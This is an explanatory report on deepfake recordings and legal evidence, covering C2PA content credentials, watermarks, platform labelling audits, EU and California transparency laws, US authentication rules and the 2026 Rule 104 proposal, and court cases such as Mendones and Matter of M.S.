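The editing program adds a new hash and signs with its own key, while the phone's manifest stays in the file underneath. A validator can now match only the newest hash to the picture, because the phone's hash was computed from pixels that this copy no longer contains. It can still confirm that the phone signed a picture and show the thumbnail the phone saved. Seeing exactly what the bin covers requires the original file.

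When she posts the picture, the website may compress it again and discard everything but the image, so a visitor who downloads the picture and checks it finds no record.

C2PA's remedy is a "soft binding", which identifies the picture by its appearance instead of its exact data. This can be a fingerprint computed from the image or an invisible watermark in the pixels. If someone has kept a copy of the manifest in an online repository, a validator can use either one to find it. But the recovered manifest can't prove that the website's copy is unaltered, because the copy's bytes have changed and no longer match the hash. The specification forbids using a soft binding in place of the hash, so a person has to compare the two pictures by eye.

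| Where the photo is | What the file carries | What a validator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the phone | The phone's manifest | Trusted signer, time, exact match |
| Edited in a program that supports C2PA | The phone's manifest and the editor's | Two signers, a list of edits, the AI edit labelled |
| Edited in a program that ignores C2PA | The phone's manifest, or nothing | A mismatch, or no credential |
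| Downloaded from a site that discards the record | Nothing | No credential |
| The same download, after a search by watermark or fingerprint | Nothing, but a repository has the record | The history of a matching picture, without an exact match |

### What a trusted credential leaves open

A trusted credential that matches its file proves that a key belonging to a particular product signed the file no later than the stamped time, and that nobody has since changed the parts the hash covers. The cryptography is strong enough that a forger would do better to work around it than to try to break it.

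Anything else in the record is only the signer's claim. C2PA's guiding principles rule out value judgements about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and leave the reader to decide whether the statements are true. The edit history, for example, is accurate only if the editing program recorded the edits correctly. The specification treats the signer as vouching for a phone's GPS position only if the phone puts it in an assertion. Storing the position in the ordinary metadata isn't enough, even when the hash covers it.

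The signer is also normally a device or program rather than a person. A credential from the passer-by's phone would identify the phone's maker and perhaps the model, but a lawyer would still need her to say that she was holding it.

A fake filmed off a screen also passes this check, and the trusted signature it gains may make it more persuasive.

Credentials do better than detection when someone presents a real video of a different crash, because a time stamp from the previous spring immediately shows that the video predates the crash in question.

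Credentials could also help someone discredit a true recording. A driver could run an unfavorable but genuine photo through an AI editing tool, make a trivial change, and circulate the copy with its AI label. C2PA's format distinguishes a file that AI made from one that AI only edited, but someone who sees a small "AI" tag on a phone screen may not know which it means. The driver would then benefit from the liar's dividend even though the label is correct.

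### Stolen keys and the Nikon failure

A thief who copied a private key from a phone or a company's server could sign fakes that validators would accept. The authority that issued the certificate can respond by revoking it. If an outside service time-stamps signatures, the thief can't backdate a fake, so the authority could in principle void only signatures dated after the theft and leave older pictures valid. An authority could also issue a certificate to someone who shouldn't have one, and every validator that trusts the authority would then accept the impostor's signatures.

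The best-documented failure of content credentials so far was in Nikon's Z6III camera. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released firmware that added a "Nikon Authenticity Service" to make the camera's images more credible. The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw, and Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Nikon's notice didn't describe the fault. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) concluded that it was almost certainly the flaw Horshack had found, which let a user combine signed and unsigned photos into one image that the camera signed as authentic even though it had not taken that picture.

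Nikon then revoked the certificates. Later that month it emailed registered users, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduced the message. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, Nikon told users that every certificate it had issued between launch and suspension was invalid, and that the credentials on images signed with them could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

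The revocation affected genuine pictures as well as forgeries. A photographer who had relied on the camera in its first days lost the proof attached to every genuine image, and an editor with an up-to-date checker would have seen a warning on a real photograph. The revocation also did not stop all the forgeries, because it has an effect only where a validator looks it up. heise's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

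Someone reported the flaw publicly within days, and Horshack had no wish to exploit it. A person trying to win a lawsuit would have kept quiet about it.

### Watermarks

A credential is stored beside the picture in the file, so any program that copies only the picture will lose it. An invisible watermark makes changes to the picture that are too small to notice, and it can survive some compression. It holds much less information than a credential, often little more than the fact that the picture came from a particular generator. The generator's maker has to add the watermark, and reading it usually requires that maker's tool.

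Google's SynthID is the most prominent watermark. Google says it has been partnering with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*), and PPC Land describes the aim as interoperable watermarking across the industry. Since December 2025, people have been able to upload a video to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made or edited it. The app identifies the segments that contain synthetic elements.

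A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's AI was used to make or edit the file. If a tool finds no watermark, the file may be genuine, it may come from a generator that doesn't add one, or heavy editing may have removed it. People will try to remove watermarks, as NewsGuard did with Sora's visible one. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but they may not survive a determined attempt.

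### Who signs, and who keeps the signature

C2PA said in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of content credentials. That is a count of organisations, so it doesn't show what share of recordings carry a credential, which is what matters to a claims handler.

The most useful account of phones is Miseviciute's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide from an advertising company. Google's Pixel 10, launched in August 2025, was the first phone to sign every photo. It labels ordinary photos "computational capture" and labels photos altered with Google's AI tools as edited with generative AI. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds credentials only to images that the user has edited with AI. Sony, Nikon and Leica have sold cameras that sign at capture. Even a Pixel 10 might not have helped in the taxi case, because the guide describes signed photos and the passer-by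 shot a video.

The rules for signers have also become stricter. Miseviciute reports that C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026, and that any product displaying the Content Credentials badge must now pass C2PA's conformance programme.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Adobe belong to the coalition, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. Members don't always add credentials to what their tools produce, however. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in March 2026 that Meta, which sits on the steering committee, did not seem to be adding them to images and videos from its own meta.ai.

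That finding came from Indicator's second audit of the platforms. The first, in October 2025, used 516 posts. For the second, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

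Whether a platform labelled a file depended heavily on the tool that made it. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the content from OpenAI's models. So the technology works when both the generator and the platform use it, and many of the failures come from companies that don't. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow". TikTok says it has labelled more than three billion pieces of content, but it missed two-thirds of Indicator's test files.

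The audit measured whether platforms tell viewers that content is AI-generated, but an honest photographer needs the record to stay in the file after upload so that an editor or insurer can check it. Platforms reportedly do worse at this. Miseviciute writes that most distribution systems still strip embedded metadata during upload. Make Influence, another marketing company, reports that most major platforms read the record, use it to apply their own label, and then remove it. Neither company describes a test, but neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and PPC Land calls stripping a failure that the industry has documented for years. A *Washington Post* article reposted by the AI Incident Database concludes that a voluntary system is "effectively useless" if platforms don't implement it.

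Content credentials can still be useful when a file goes straight from the signer to the person checking it, because no platform can remove them along the way. This happens when a claimant emails the original file, an insurer's own app takes the photographs, or a publisher signs its footage and links to the signed copy. An anonymous clip that reaches an editor through three social networks may have lost its credentials.

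### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has imposed separate duties on companies that supply AI generators and those that use them. Suppliers, which the Act calls providers, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can recognise the output as artificial. Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The law firm Cobalt adds that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible.

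A deployer (someone who uses the system) must disclose deepfakes, and the grace period never applied to that duty. According to the European Commission's summary, the Act's definition of a deepfake covers objects, places and events as well as people, so a convincing fake picture of a dented blue car would count. PPC Land puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Union's July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), simplified other parts of the Act. PPC Land reports that the provisional deal behind the amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 but kept the August date for Article 50.

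Suppliers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, which the Commission published in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The code requires images, audio and video to carry at least signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark, presumably because either can fail alone. Signatories must also offer a detection tool, free to almost all users, that gives a signed result with a hash of the submitted file. A claims handler could keep that result as a record of what the tool found.

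The code leaves gaps for anyone checking a clip of unknown origin. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work together, so for now a careful editor has to try each company's tool. The code encourages platforms to preserve metadata but does not require it. Its drafters thought detectors for unmarked files were not mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements, which fits those detectors' poor results on new generators.

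California's AI Transparency Act also relies on embedded data. It passed in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, set its start for 2 August 2026. AB 853 also gave large online platforms duties from January 2027, including one not to knowingly strip provenance data that meets recognised standards. It required makers of new cameras and phones to offer embedded provenance from January 2028. In September 2026 California changed the Act again with SB 1000, which, according to Miseviciute, removed the visible-label option and kept only the embedded data. SB 1000 may also have changed other details of the timetable. If the platform duty takes effect as written in AB 853, it will address the stripping problem more directly than anything in the European code. China already requires both visible and embedded labels, and in April 2026 its internet regulator publicly warned three ByteDance services for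 not labelling AI content properly.

These laws do little to stop a deliberate forger. They bind companies that can be fined, but a fraudster can run an open-source generator at home that adds no marks. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which probably describes most people who would fake a photo for their own insurance claim. Fraud law already covers them, but it doesn't require a watermark. The transparency laws should make a mark more informative, but an unmarked file may still be AI-generated.

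### People without credentials

The case for credentials rests mostly on how badly detection is going. A detector has to learn the flaws of each new generator, whereas a signature check works the same way however good the fakes become. An honest person can also sign a recording when making it, for almost nothing, instead of hiring an expert two years later. In a January 2025 information sheet, the US National Security Agency recommended that organisations start preparing to use credentials and called it a misconception that they matter only to photojournalists. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4), a 2024 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, surveyed provenance tracking, watermarking and detection and did not treat any of them as sufficient alone.

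The human rights group WITNESS has warned since at least 2019, when it published *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, that once some recordings carry a mark of authenticity, people will start to distrust those that don't. Recordings without the mark would often come from people who have old or cheap phones, or who have good reason to hide who and where they are, such as someone filming police violence under a repressive government. Their footage may be genuine and important.

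C2PA says that the system is opt-in and that a missing credential is not evidence against a file. Its specification strongly encourages companies to let users control what the record includes. A later signer can redact some assertions but must declare the redaction in the new claim. The signer need not be a named person. Google went further with the Pixel 10 and gave each photo its own certificate, so that nobody can use the signatures to link two pictures to the same phone.

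This protects anonymity fairly well, at least on devices whose makers make the effort. It deals less well with distrust, because photographers who choose not to sign a file can't control how an insurer or editor treats it.

A missing credential is stronger evidence that a recording is fake when more genuine recordings carry credentials. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 files are fake and, for simplicity, that no fake carries a trusted credential. If 10% of the genuine files carry one, the unsigned files consist of 3,000 fakes and 6,300 genuine files. An unsigned file then has a 32% chance of being fake, only slightly above the 30% for the whole set. If 90% of the genuine files carry one, only 700 genuine files are unsigned, and the chance rises to 81%.

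The lower figure is probably nearer the truth today, because platforms strip records and most phones sign nothing by default. An institution that rejected unsigned recordings now would be making a clear mistake. But the objection gets stronger as credentials become more widely used. In the second case, suspecting an unsigned file is reasonable on average, but the suspicion falls on 700 honest people, who would probably be disproportionately those with old phones or something to fear.

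If 10,000 ordinary insurance claims included 100 fakes and 90% of the genuine files were signed, about 91% of the unsigned files would still be genuine. A missing credential, like a detector's flag, would then justify checking a claim further but not refusing it.

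## What must a party show before a court admits a recording?

One witness who says that a video shows what happened is usually enough for an American judge to let a jury see it. The judge can admit it without a signed file, a detector result or the camera itself. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied, set this standard and took effect in 1975. The rules leave the judge only a small part of the decision about whether a recording is genuine.

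Suppose a courier's van reverses into a woman's porch while she is standing on it, breaks her leg and drives off. Her doorbell camera records the courier's logo on the van and a man's voice saying "Just go, nobody saw." The camera sends the clip to its maker's server, and she downloads a copy to her phone and emails it to her lawyer. The courier, a company from another state, denies that its van was there, and she sues it in federal court.

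### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

A judge must often decide preliminary questions about a piece of evidence before the jury hears it. Under Rule 104(a), the judge alone decides most of them. If a defendant objects that the police forced a confession out of him, for instance, the judge decides whether they did. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the party offering the evidence must prove such facts by a preponderance of the evidence. The judge may consider inadmissible evidence, such as a written statement that the jury will never see.

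Rule 104(b) applies when evidence matters only if some other fact is true. *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) quotes a 1972 example from the rule's drafters, in which a letter appears to come from Y and contains an admission. The letter proves nothing unless Y wrote or authorised it. The judge decides only whether the jury has enough evidence to find that Y did, and the jury decides whether he did. Authentication works the same way. The doorbell clip proves nothing against the courier unless the camera recorded it, so Rule 901(a) requires only evidence sufficient to support a finding that the clip is what the homeowner says it is.

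The difference matters most when the judge has doubts. Suppose she hears both sides and thinks there is a 30% chance that the clip is genuine. If Rule 104(a) governed, she would exclude it, since 30% falls short of a preponderance. Under Rule 901(a), the clip is authentic enough to go to the jury if a reasonable juror could believe the homeowner and put the chance above 50%, whatever the judge's own estimate. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a judge applying this standard does not weigh the credibility of the witnesses.

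The standard is low partly because the whole case can turn on whether a letter or video is genuine, and a judge who settled that question would leave the jury little to do. The usual theory also holds that jurors can deal with a forgery themselves, because they will ignore a letter if they decide that someone forged it. A forced confession, however, may keep influencing them even after they learn how the police got it, so the judge decides whether they hear it at all.

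Lawyers call the judge's question admissibility and the jury's question weight. After the judge admits the clip, the courier can cross-examine the homeowner, call an expert and argue that the clip is a deepfake, and the jury can decide to give it no weight. But the courier's lawyer needs some basis for claiming the clip is fake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, points out that judges can already exclude general claims that nobody can trust any recording. Rule 403 lets them keep out evidence that would confuse jurors much more than it would help them. In 2019 an appeals court upheld a judge who had barred a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages.

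### Ways to authenticate the clip

Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that meets the standard. The most familiar is testimony from a witness with knowledge (Rule 901(b)(1)). The homeowner can testify that she was on the porch and that the clip shows what happened. If she had been asleep indoors, she could still testify that she owns the doorbell, that it records whatever moves in front of it, and that she downloaded this clip from her account.

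Under Rule 901(b)(4), a lawyer can rely on a recording's distinctive characteristics, such as its appearance or contents, taken together with the circumstances. The clip shows her porch, her cracked flowerpot and a van with the courier's logo, at about the time a parcel arrived next door. Each detail makes it more likely that the clip is genuine, but a forger with real footage from the same doorbell can copy most of them.

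Under Rule 901(b)(5), a former colleague who had often spoken to the driver could identify his voice on the recording. She doesn't need to be an expert, and it doesn't matter when she heard him speak, as long as she knew then that it was him. An honest witness would also identify a good voice clone as the driver, because she can only say that the voice sounds like his.

The last route, Rule 901(b)(9), requires evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. An engineer from the doorbell company could explain how the device detects movement, stamps the time and uploads the clip. A forger would find this hard to get around if the clip came from the company's server. If it came from the homeowner's phone, the engineer's account shows how the doorbell makes a genuine clip, but not that this clip is genuine.

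Lawyers don't seem to use Rule 901(b)(9) much. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed the rule. The party offering the evidence relied on it in only two, and 13 of the 19 also discussed a witness with knowledge. Written opinions leave out the many exhibits that nobody contests, so lawyers may use the rule more often than these counts suggest.

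The essay also found that several judges had read "accurate result" as requiring proof that a device is reliable, which is more than Rule 901(a) requires. One appeals court considered whether a witness had shown that an Apple AirTag was accurate. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat tracking data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. So a lawyer who explains how a machine works may face a stricter test than one who calls a witness to vouch for the result. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because he thinks a system's reliability is not a question of authentication. The advisory committee agreed in November 2025 that the provision is an odd fit, but it would not remove it without studying what else depends on it.

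### Certificates and copies

The homeowner can sometimes replace a witness with a certificate. Rule 902 lists self-authenticating evidence, for which nobody has to testify to satisfy Rule 901. Rule 902(13), one of two provisions for electronic evidence added in 2017, covers records that an electronic system generates. A qualified employee of the doorbell company could certify that its system produces accurate results, and the lawyer could then offer the clip from the company's server without bringing the employee to court.

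Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, a storage medium or a file. A technician certifies that the copy matches its source, normally by comparing their hashes. If the technician copied the clip from the homeowner's phone, matching hashes prove that the jury is watching the clip from her phone, but they don't show how it got there.

Under either rule, the lawyer must give the courier written notice before trial and let it inspect the record and the certificate. The courier can still object. According to the committee's note to Rule 902(13), a certificate of authenticity doesn't prevent an opponent from arguing that the information is unreliable.

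Rule 1002 normally requires the original when a party wants to prove what a recording contains. For electronic data, though, Rule 1001 counts any printout or other readable output as an original if it accurately reflects the data. Rule 1003 admits a duplicate on the same terms as an original, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair. So the federal rules don't usually require the camera's own file, although a forensic examiner would ask for it.

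If the courier raises a genuine question, the homeowner may have to produce the file from the server. If the doorbell company has already deleted it, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of its contents, as long as she didn't lose or destroy the original in bad faith. This exception will probably come up often with security footage.

### Where a good fake gets through

Now suppose the homeowner fell off the porch by herself. She takes a real clip of the empty porch from her doorbell account, uses an AI generator to add the van and the voice, and saves the result on her phone. She then testifies that the clip is what her doorbell recorded and that it shows how she broke her leg.

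The fake passes Rule 901(a) at that moment because a reasonable juror could believe her, and the rule doesn't require the server's copy, the doorbell or an expert. The porch in the clip really is hers, and a technician could honestly certify that the file in court matches the one on her phone.

An expert witness for the courier might not change the ruling. If the expert says that the shadow under the van is wrong and the homeowner swears that the clip is real, a reasonable juror could still believe her, so the expert's evidence normally affects how much weight the jury gives the clip, not whether the court admits it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the advisory committee's reporter, told its members in May 2026 that under current law, a party facing a credible accusation that its video is a deepfake can get it before the jury by calling a witness who merely "recognizes" the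 people in it. A witness could also be honestly mistaken, as the homeowner might be if a neighbour had faked the clip and sent it to her while she was in hospital.

A forger risks more from the rest of the case than from Rule 901. The courier can subpoena the doorbell company for its server copy of the recording and the upload log, and can produce the van's GPS record. If the server has no recording from that hour, the claim would probably fail, and the homeowner would risk prosecution for perjury. But these checks work only if the opponent suspects a forgery and can afford to investigate before the records disappear.

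The low bar helps people with genuine recordings. If the van did hit her, the homeowner can show the jury her clip without paying a forensic examiner. If the judge wrongly excluded it, she might have no other evidence. That is a good reason to admit doubtful recordings, as long as juries have some way of recognising the fakes. In practice, this means the opponent has to show them something besides the clip.

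### The 2026 proposal to rewrite Rule 104

The *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2026), released for public comment in August, would change both parts of Rule 104. Rule 104(a) would gain a sentence requiring the party that offers evidence to establish preliminary facts by a preponderance, unless another rule provides otherwise. This would only codify *Bourjaily*. The committee proposed it because some judges and lawyers had been treating requirements for admission as matters for the jury to weigh.

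The change to Rule 104(b) is more ambitious, though perhaps mostly in theory. It would abolish "conditional relevance", the idea that some evidence is relevant only if another fact is true. The committee adopted evidence scholar Ronald Allen's argument that all evidence depends on other facts in this way. A gun found on a defendant is relevant to a robbery only if the robber had a gun, just as the letter is relevant only if Y wrote it. The old wording also had the odd result that ordinary questions of relevance technically fell under Rule 104(a) and its higher standard. Under the new text, evidence is relevant if the jury "could reasonably find" that it makes a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. The judge may consider the evidence itself, other evidence, and common knowledge and experience.

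None of this would make it harder to admit the doorbell clip. The committee's note lists Rule 901 among the rules that keep a lower standard, and treats "could reasonably find" and "sufficient to support a finding" as equivalent. A lawyer might argue that it is now common knowledge that people can easily fake a video, but the homeowner's testimony would still be enough.

The note justifies the lower standard on the grounds that the jury can usually judge such facts as well as the court, with "little to no risk" of being misled. Legal training didn't help participants detect deepfakes in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study, so jurors are probably as good as judges at assessing a clip by watching it. But the participants did poorly, so it is hard to believe that a deepfake carries little risk of misleading a jury. A judge would have an advantage only by doing more than watching, for example by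 ordering the server's records or hearing experts before the trial.

Comments are due by 15 February 2027, and the changes could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) but has not published it for comment. That rule would require more proof from the party offering a recording once its opponent had produced real evidence of AI fabrication. In November Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

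### England, Canada and India

In English civil cases, Rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules treats a party as admitting that a document disclosed to it is authentic unless it serves a notice requiring the other side to prove the document at trial. The rule covers video because a document is anything that records information. The deadline for the notice is the last date for serving witness statements or seven days after disclosure, whichever is later. If the courier served notice in time, the homeowner would have to prove that the clip was genuine. A judge would decide whether they had done so, without a jury in almost all civil cases.

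The rule saves the cost of proving documents that nobody doubts, but a courier who notices the odd shadow a month after the deadline may need the court's permission to challenge the clip. Similarly, in American civil courts, each side lists its exhibits before trial, and a party that doesn't object within 14 days normally loses the right to contest their authenticity.

Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, which applies to criminal cases and other matters under federal law, requires the party offering an electronic document to present evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be. This standard is close to the American one. Kelly Friedman, a litigator whom Mach interviewed, objects to a separate presumption in the Act that favours electronic evidence stored on a system that was working properly. She thinks many deepfakes could easily meet that standard,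 and that courts in effect ask only whether something is technically a photograph, admit it and decide later how much weight it deserves. The presumption concerns the integrity of the storage system, while section 31.1 deals with authenticity, but her practical worry is sound because a phone that works properly stores a fake as accurately as a real clip.

Ontario plans to go further in civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on 3 November that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release them that month.

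India requires a certificate each time a party submits a computer's output as evidence. The requirement is in Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, which replaced the Indian Evidence Act in July 2024. The person in charge of the device signs one part of the certificate and an expert signs the other. The certificate also gives the file's hash and names the hash algorithm. Under the old law, the Supreme Court of India held in 2020 that a certificate was mandatory unless the owner brought the original device to court. It also allowed a party to ask the court to order a certificate from someone who refused to provide one.

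The hash required in India lets a court detect whether anyone has changed the file since someone computed the hash, but not whether the file was already fake. The expert might notice something wrong, but the form mainly covers the device and the copy and doesn't require the expert to certify that the events happened. A careful forger could therefore complete it without much trouble. A court could also exclude a genuine clip because a signature is missing.

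### What judges are told to ask

Some judicial bodies have responded with guidance instead of new rules. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, released an updated, nonbinding document on AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, 2026). The document explains how judges should apply existing principles such as authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination now that footage is easy to fake, according to Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

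Lee, a Canadian lawyer, writes that the Council warns judges about the liar's dividend as well as about fabricated evidence. A judge shouldn't accept a claim of fabrication just because the technology exists, or dismiss it out of hand, but should decide it on the rest of the evidence. The guidance cites two Ontario decisions from 2025. In one, the court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

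The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that advises US state judges, has published bench cards, short guides that a judge can consult during a hearing. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* groups a judge's questions under source, chain of custody, metadata and verification. To check the source of the doorbell clip, a judge could ask which device recorded it and whether that device still exists. Chain of custody would cover each step from the server to the phone to the lawyer's inbox, and who could have changed the file at each one. Metadata would cover whether the file's recorded times match the homeowner's account. For verification, the judge could ask whether anyone has compared the clip with the server's copy or with other evidence of the crash.

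These questions would catch the forged clip if the server's copy still existed, because the homeowner would have to explain why the two differ. But under Rule 901(a), a judge who gets vague answers still has to admit the clip if a reasonable juror could believe the homeowner. The questions are more useful before trial, when the judge can still order the doorbell company to preserve its records and the courier can still ask for them.

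NCSC also suggests that judges appoint a neutral expert when a case is technically complex or the authenticity of an item is unclear. That would help a party who can't afford an expert, and the expert wouldn't be working for either side. But someone has to pay the expert, and many disputes involving a doorbell clip are worth less than the fee.

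## What have courts done when a recording was called fake?

In most reported cases, the person who called a recording fake offered no support for the claim and lost. Judges have also caught deepfakes, but the best-known ones were so poor that the judge could see the problem herself. New York's highest court departed from this pattern in February 2026 by excluding videos that nobody had shown to be false. Iowa's highest court did the opposite eight months later. Prosecutors have also begun to bring cases in which they must prove that a recording is synthetic, and New Hampshire's first trial under its deepfake law ended in an acquittal.

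### Fakes offered as genuine

Ariel and Maridol Mendones were suing the property company Cushman & Wakefield in a California state court without a lawyer. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when there is no real dispute about the facts. Their exhibits included videos in which a witness called Geri Haas appeared to speak to the camera. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected nine of the exhibits, according to eDiscovery Today, which reproduces long passages of her order.

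She compared two of the Haas videos with a third that seemed to show the real person. The faces were similar, but the accent, rhythm, gestures and choice of words were very different. The figure in the suspect videos spoke in a monotone and didn't pause where a person would, the mouth didn't match the words, and the picture looped. Another exhibit was supposed to be a doorbell camera's photograph of a man, but he was in colour and the background was in black and white. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* adds that Maridol Mendones had told the judge at an earlier hearing that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she couldn't reach them.

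Nobody had to meet a formal burden of proof about the videos. Kolakowski raised the problem herself and in July ordered the plaintiffs, under threat of sanctions, to answer questions about the exhibits. Maridol Mendones tried to blame Haas. The judge responded by citing one video's metadata, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 as the device that filmed it. That phone could not have made the video with Apple's own AI tools, which were introduced with iOS 18 and required an iPhone 15 Pro.

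The metadata undermined the plaintiffs' account, but it is weaker proof of forgery than it looks. Anyone can edit metadata, and Kolakowski said she was assuming it was true. An old phone can also film a deepfake playing on a screen, or store one made elsewhere. The comparison with the genuine video, which the plaintiffs had supplied themselves, was much better evidence.

On 9 September 2025 Kolakowski imposed a terminating sanction, which ends a party's case as a punishment, whatever its merits, because she found that the plaintiffs had intentionally submitted false evidence. They had contested her provisional ruling but did not turn up to argue against it. She decided not to refer them to prosecutors because she thought that would be both too severe and not remedial enough.

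Kolakowski found at least five exhibits to be fake or altered. She suspected others but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. This did not affect the outcome, because she dismissed the whole case. Without the obvious fakes, the doubtful exhibits might have stayed in the case.

In an April memo, *Deepfakes and Draft Rule 901(c)*, Capra (2026), the reporter of the federal advisory committee on evidence rules, calls the Haas videos apparently one of the worst deepfakes ever. He accepts that the threat of dismissal may deter many forgers. But it deters only those who expect the judge to notice the fake. Legal Futures quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, calling the case "a warning shot" because the technology had already moved past fakes of this quality.

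In *United States v. Hernandez*, a federal case in the Western District of Texas, an informant's false audiovisual material led to the indictment of an innocent person. Nobody has established that AI made the material, so it is not a proven deepfake.

A false recording can easily get through the indictment stage, because a federal grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side and the rules on authentication don't apply to it. No opponent is there to ask for the original file, and no judge compares the exhibits as Kolakowski did. The accused can usually challenge the recording only after being charged, and by then they may already have lost their job or liberty because of an arrest.

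### The hacked camera in New York

In *Mendones* the judge had a genuine video of the same person for comparison. In *Matter of M.S.*, a New York child protection case, the judges had strong evidence that the setting was real but no direct evidence about whether the events were real. The FBI had searched the computer of a Syracuse man it suspected of trading in child abuse material. He told an agent that he had been breaking into home security cameras for years and that in 2019 he had saved clips of what he took to be a man abusing his stepdaughter. The agent found three clips with time stamps from the summer of 2019 and a screenshot of the camera's login details, which led police to a family in Erie County.

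The county accused the mother of failing to protect her daughter, who was 14 in 2019, and her younger son from the mother's live-in boyfriend. The videos were the county's only evidence of abuse. The mother, the boyfriend, the children and the hacker did not testify. The daughter had denied any abuse in an interview at 17, but the trial judge watched a recording of the interview and thought she was too afraid to speak honestly.

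The county relied on two witnesses to authenticate the videos. The FBI agent explained how he had found them and said he had noticed nothing that suggested tampering. A state police investigator who had searched the home testified that the living room matched the one in the videos, including the furniture. The mother had told police that still images from the videos showed her daughter and her boyfriend. Officers had also found objects in the couple's bedroom that appeared in the videos. The trial judge admitted the videos and found that the mother had abused both children. An intermediate appeals court upheld the findings in 2024, with one judge dissenting.

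The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reversed by 4 votes to 3 and dismissed the case. In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Chief Judge Wilson (2026) wrote for the majority that the county, which offered the videos as evidence, had to make a sufficient threshold showing that they were reliable. The court had set out how to do this for video in *People v. Patterson* (1999). Someone who saw the events, or who operated, installed or maintained the equipment, can testify that the video is accurate. A witness, who need not be an expert, can also establish that it "truly and accurately represents what was before the camera".

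*Patterson* concerned a grocery store robbery. The owner gave police the surveillance tape two weeks later but died before the trial, and an officer testified that the tape matched the store's layout. The court held that this wasn't enough to authenticate the tape. Wilson thought Erie County's evidence was weaker. The store owner was a businessman with no apparent motive to lie, while the hacker was facing prosecution when he spoke to the FBI. The store's tape was complete, but the county had only excerpts that the hacker had chosen from footage nobody recovered. About two and a half years passed before the FBI found those clips, compared with two weeks for the store's tape.

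The majority also gave little weight to the matching living room. Wilson wrote that forgers usually start from footage of real people and places and change only the part they want to, so an accurate background doesn't show that the events happened. The forged doorbell clip in the earlier example would work the same way, with a real porch and an invented van.

Wilson stressed that the court was deciding only whether the county had done enough to show that the videos were genuine, not whether anybody had altered them. He wrote that the agent or the hacker might have been able to authenticate them, and that the children would not necessarily have had to testify. The agent's short answer didn't help because no lawyer had asked whether he had examined the files for tampering or knew how to.

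The dissenting judges thought the majority had worried about a forgery nobody had alleged at trial. Judge Shirley Troutman pointed out that no one had said "deepfake" in the Family Court. The lawyers had objected to the gap in the chain of custody and suggested that somebody might have altered the videos. The theory that the family scenes were real and the abuse invented appeared only on appeal. Troutman also read *Patterson* more narrowly. In that case the court had reversed the conviction on another ground and discussed the tape only because there would be further proceedings. It had also said that reasonable inferences could ordinarily supply the foundation for admitting a recording.

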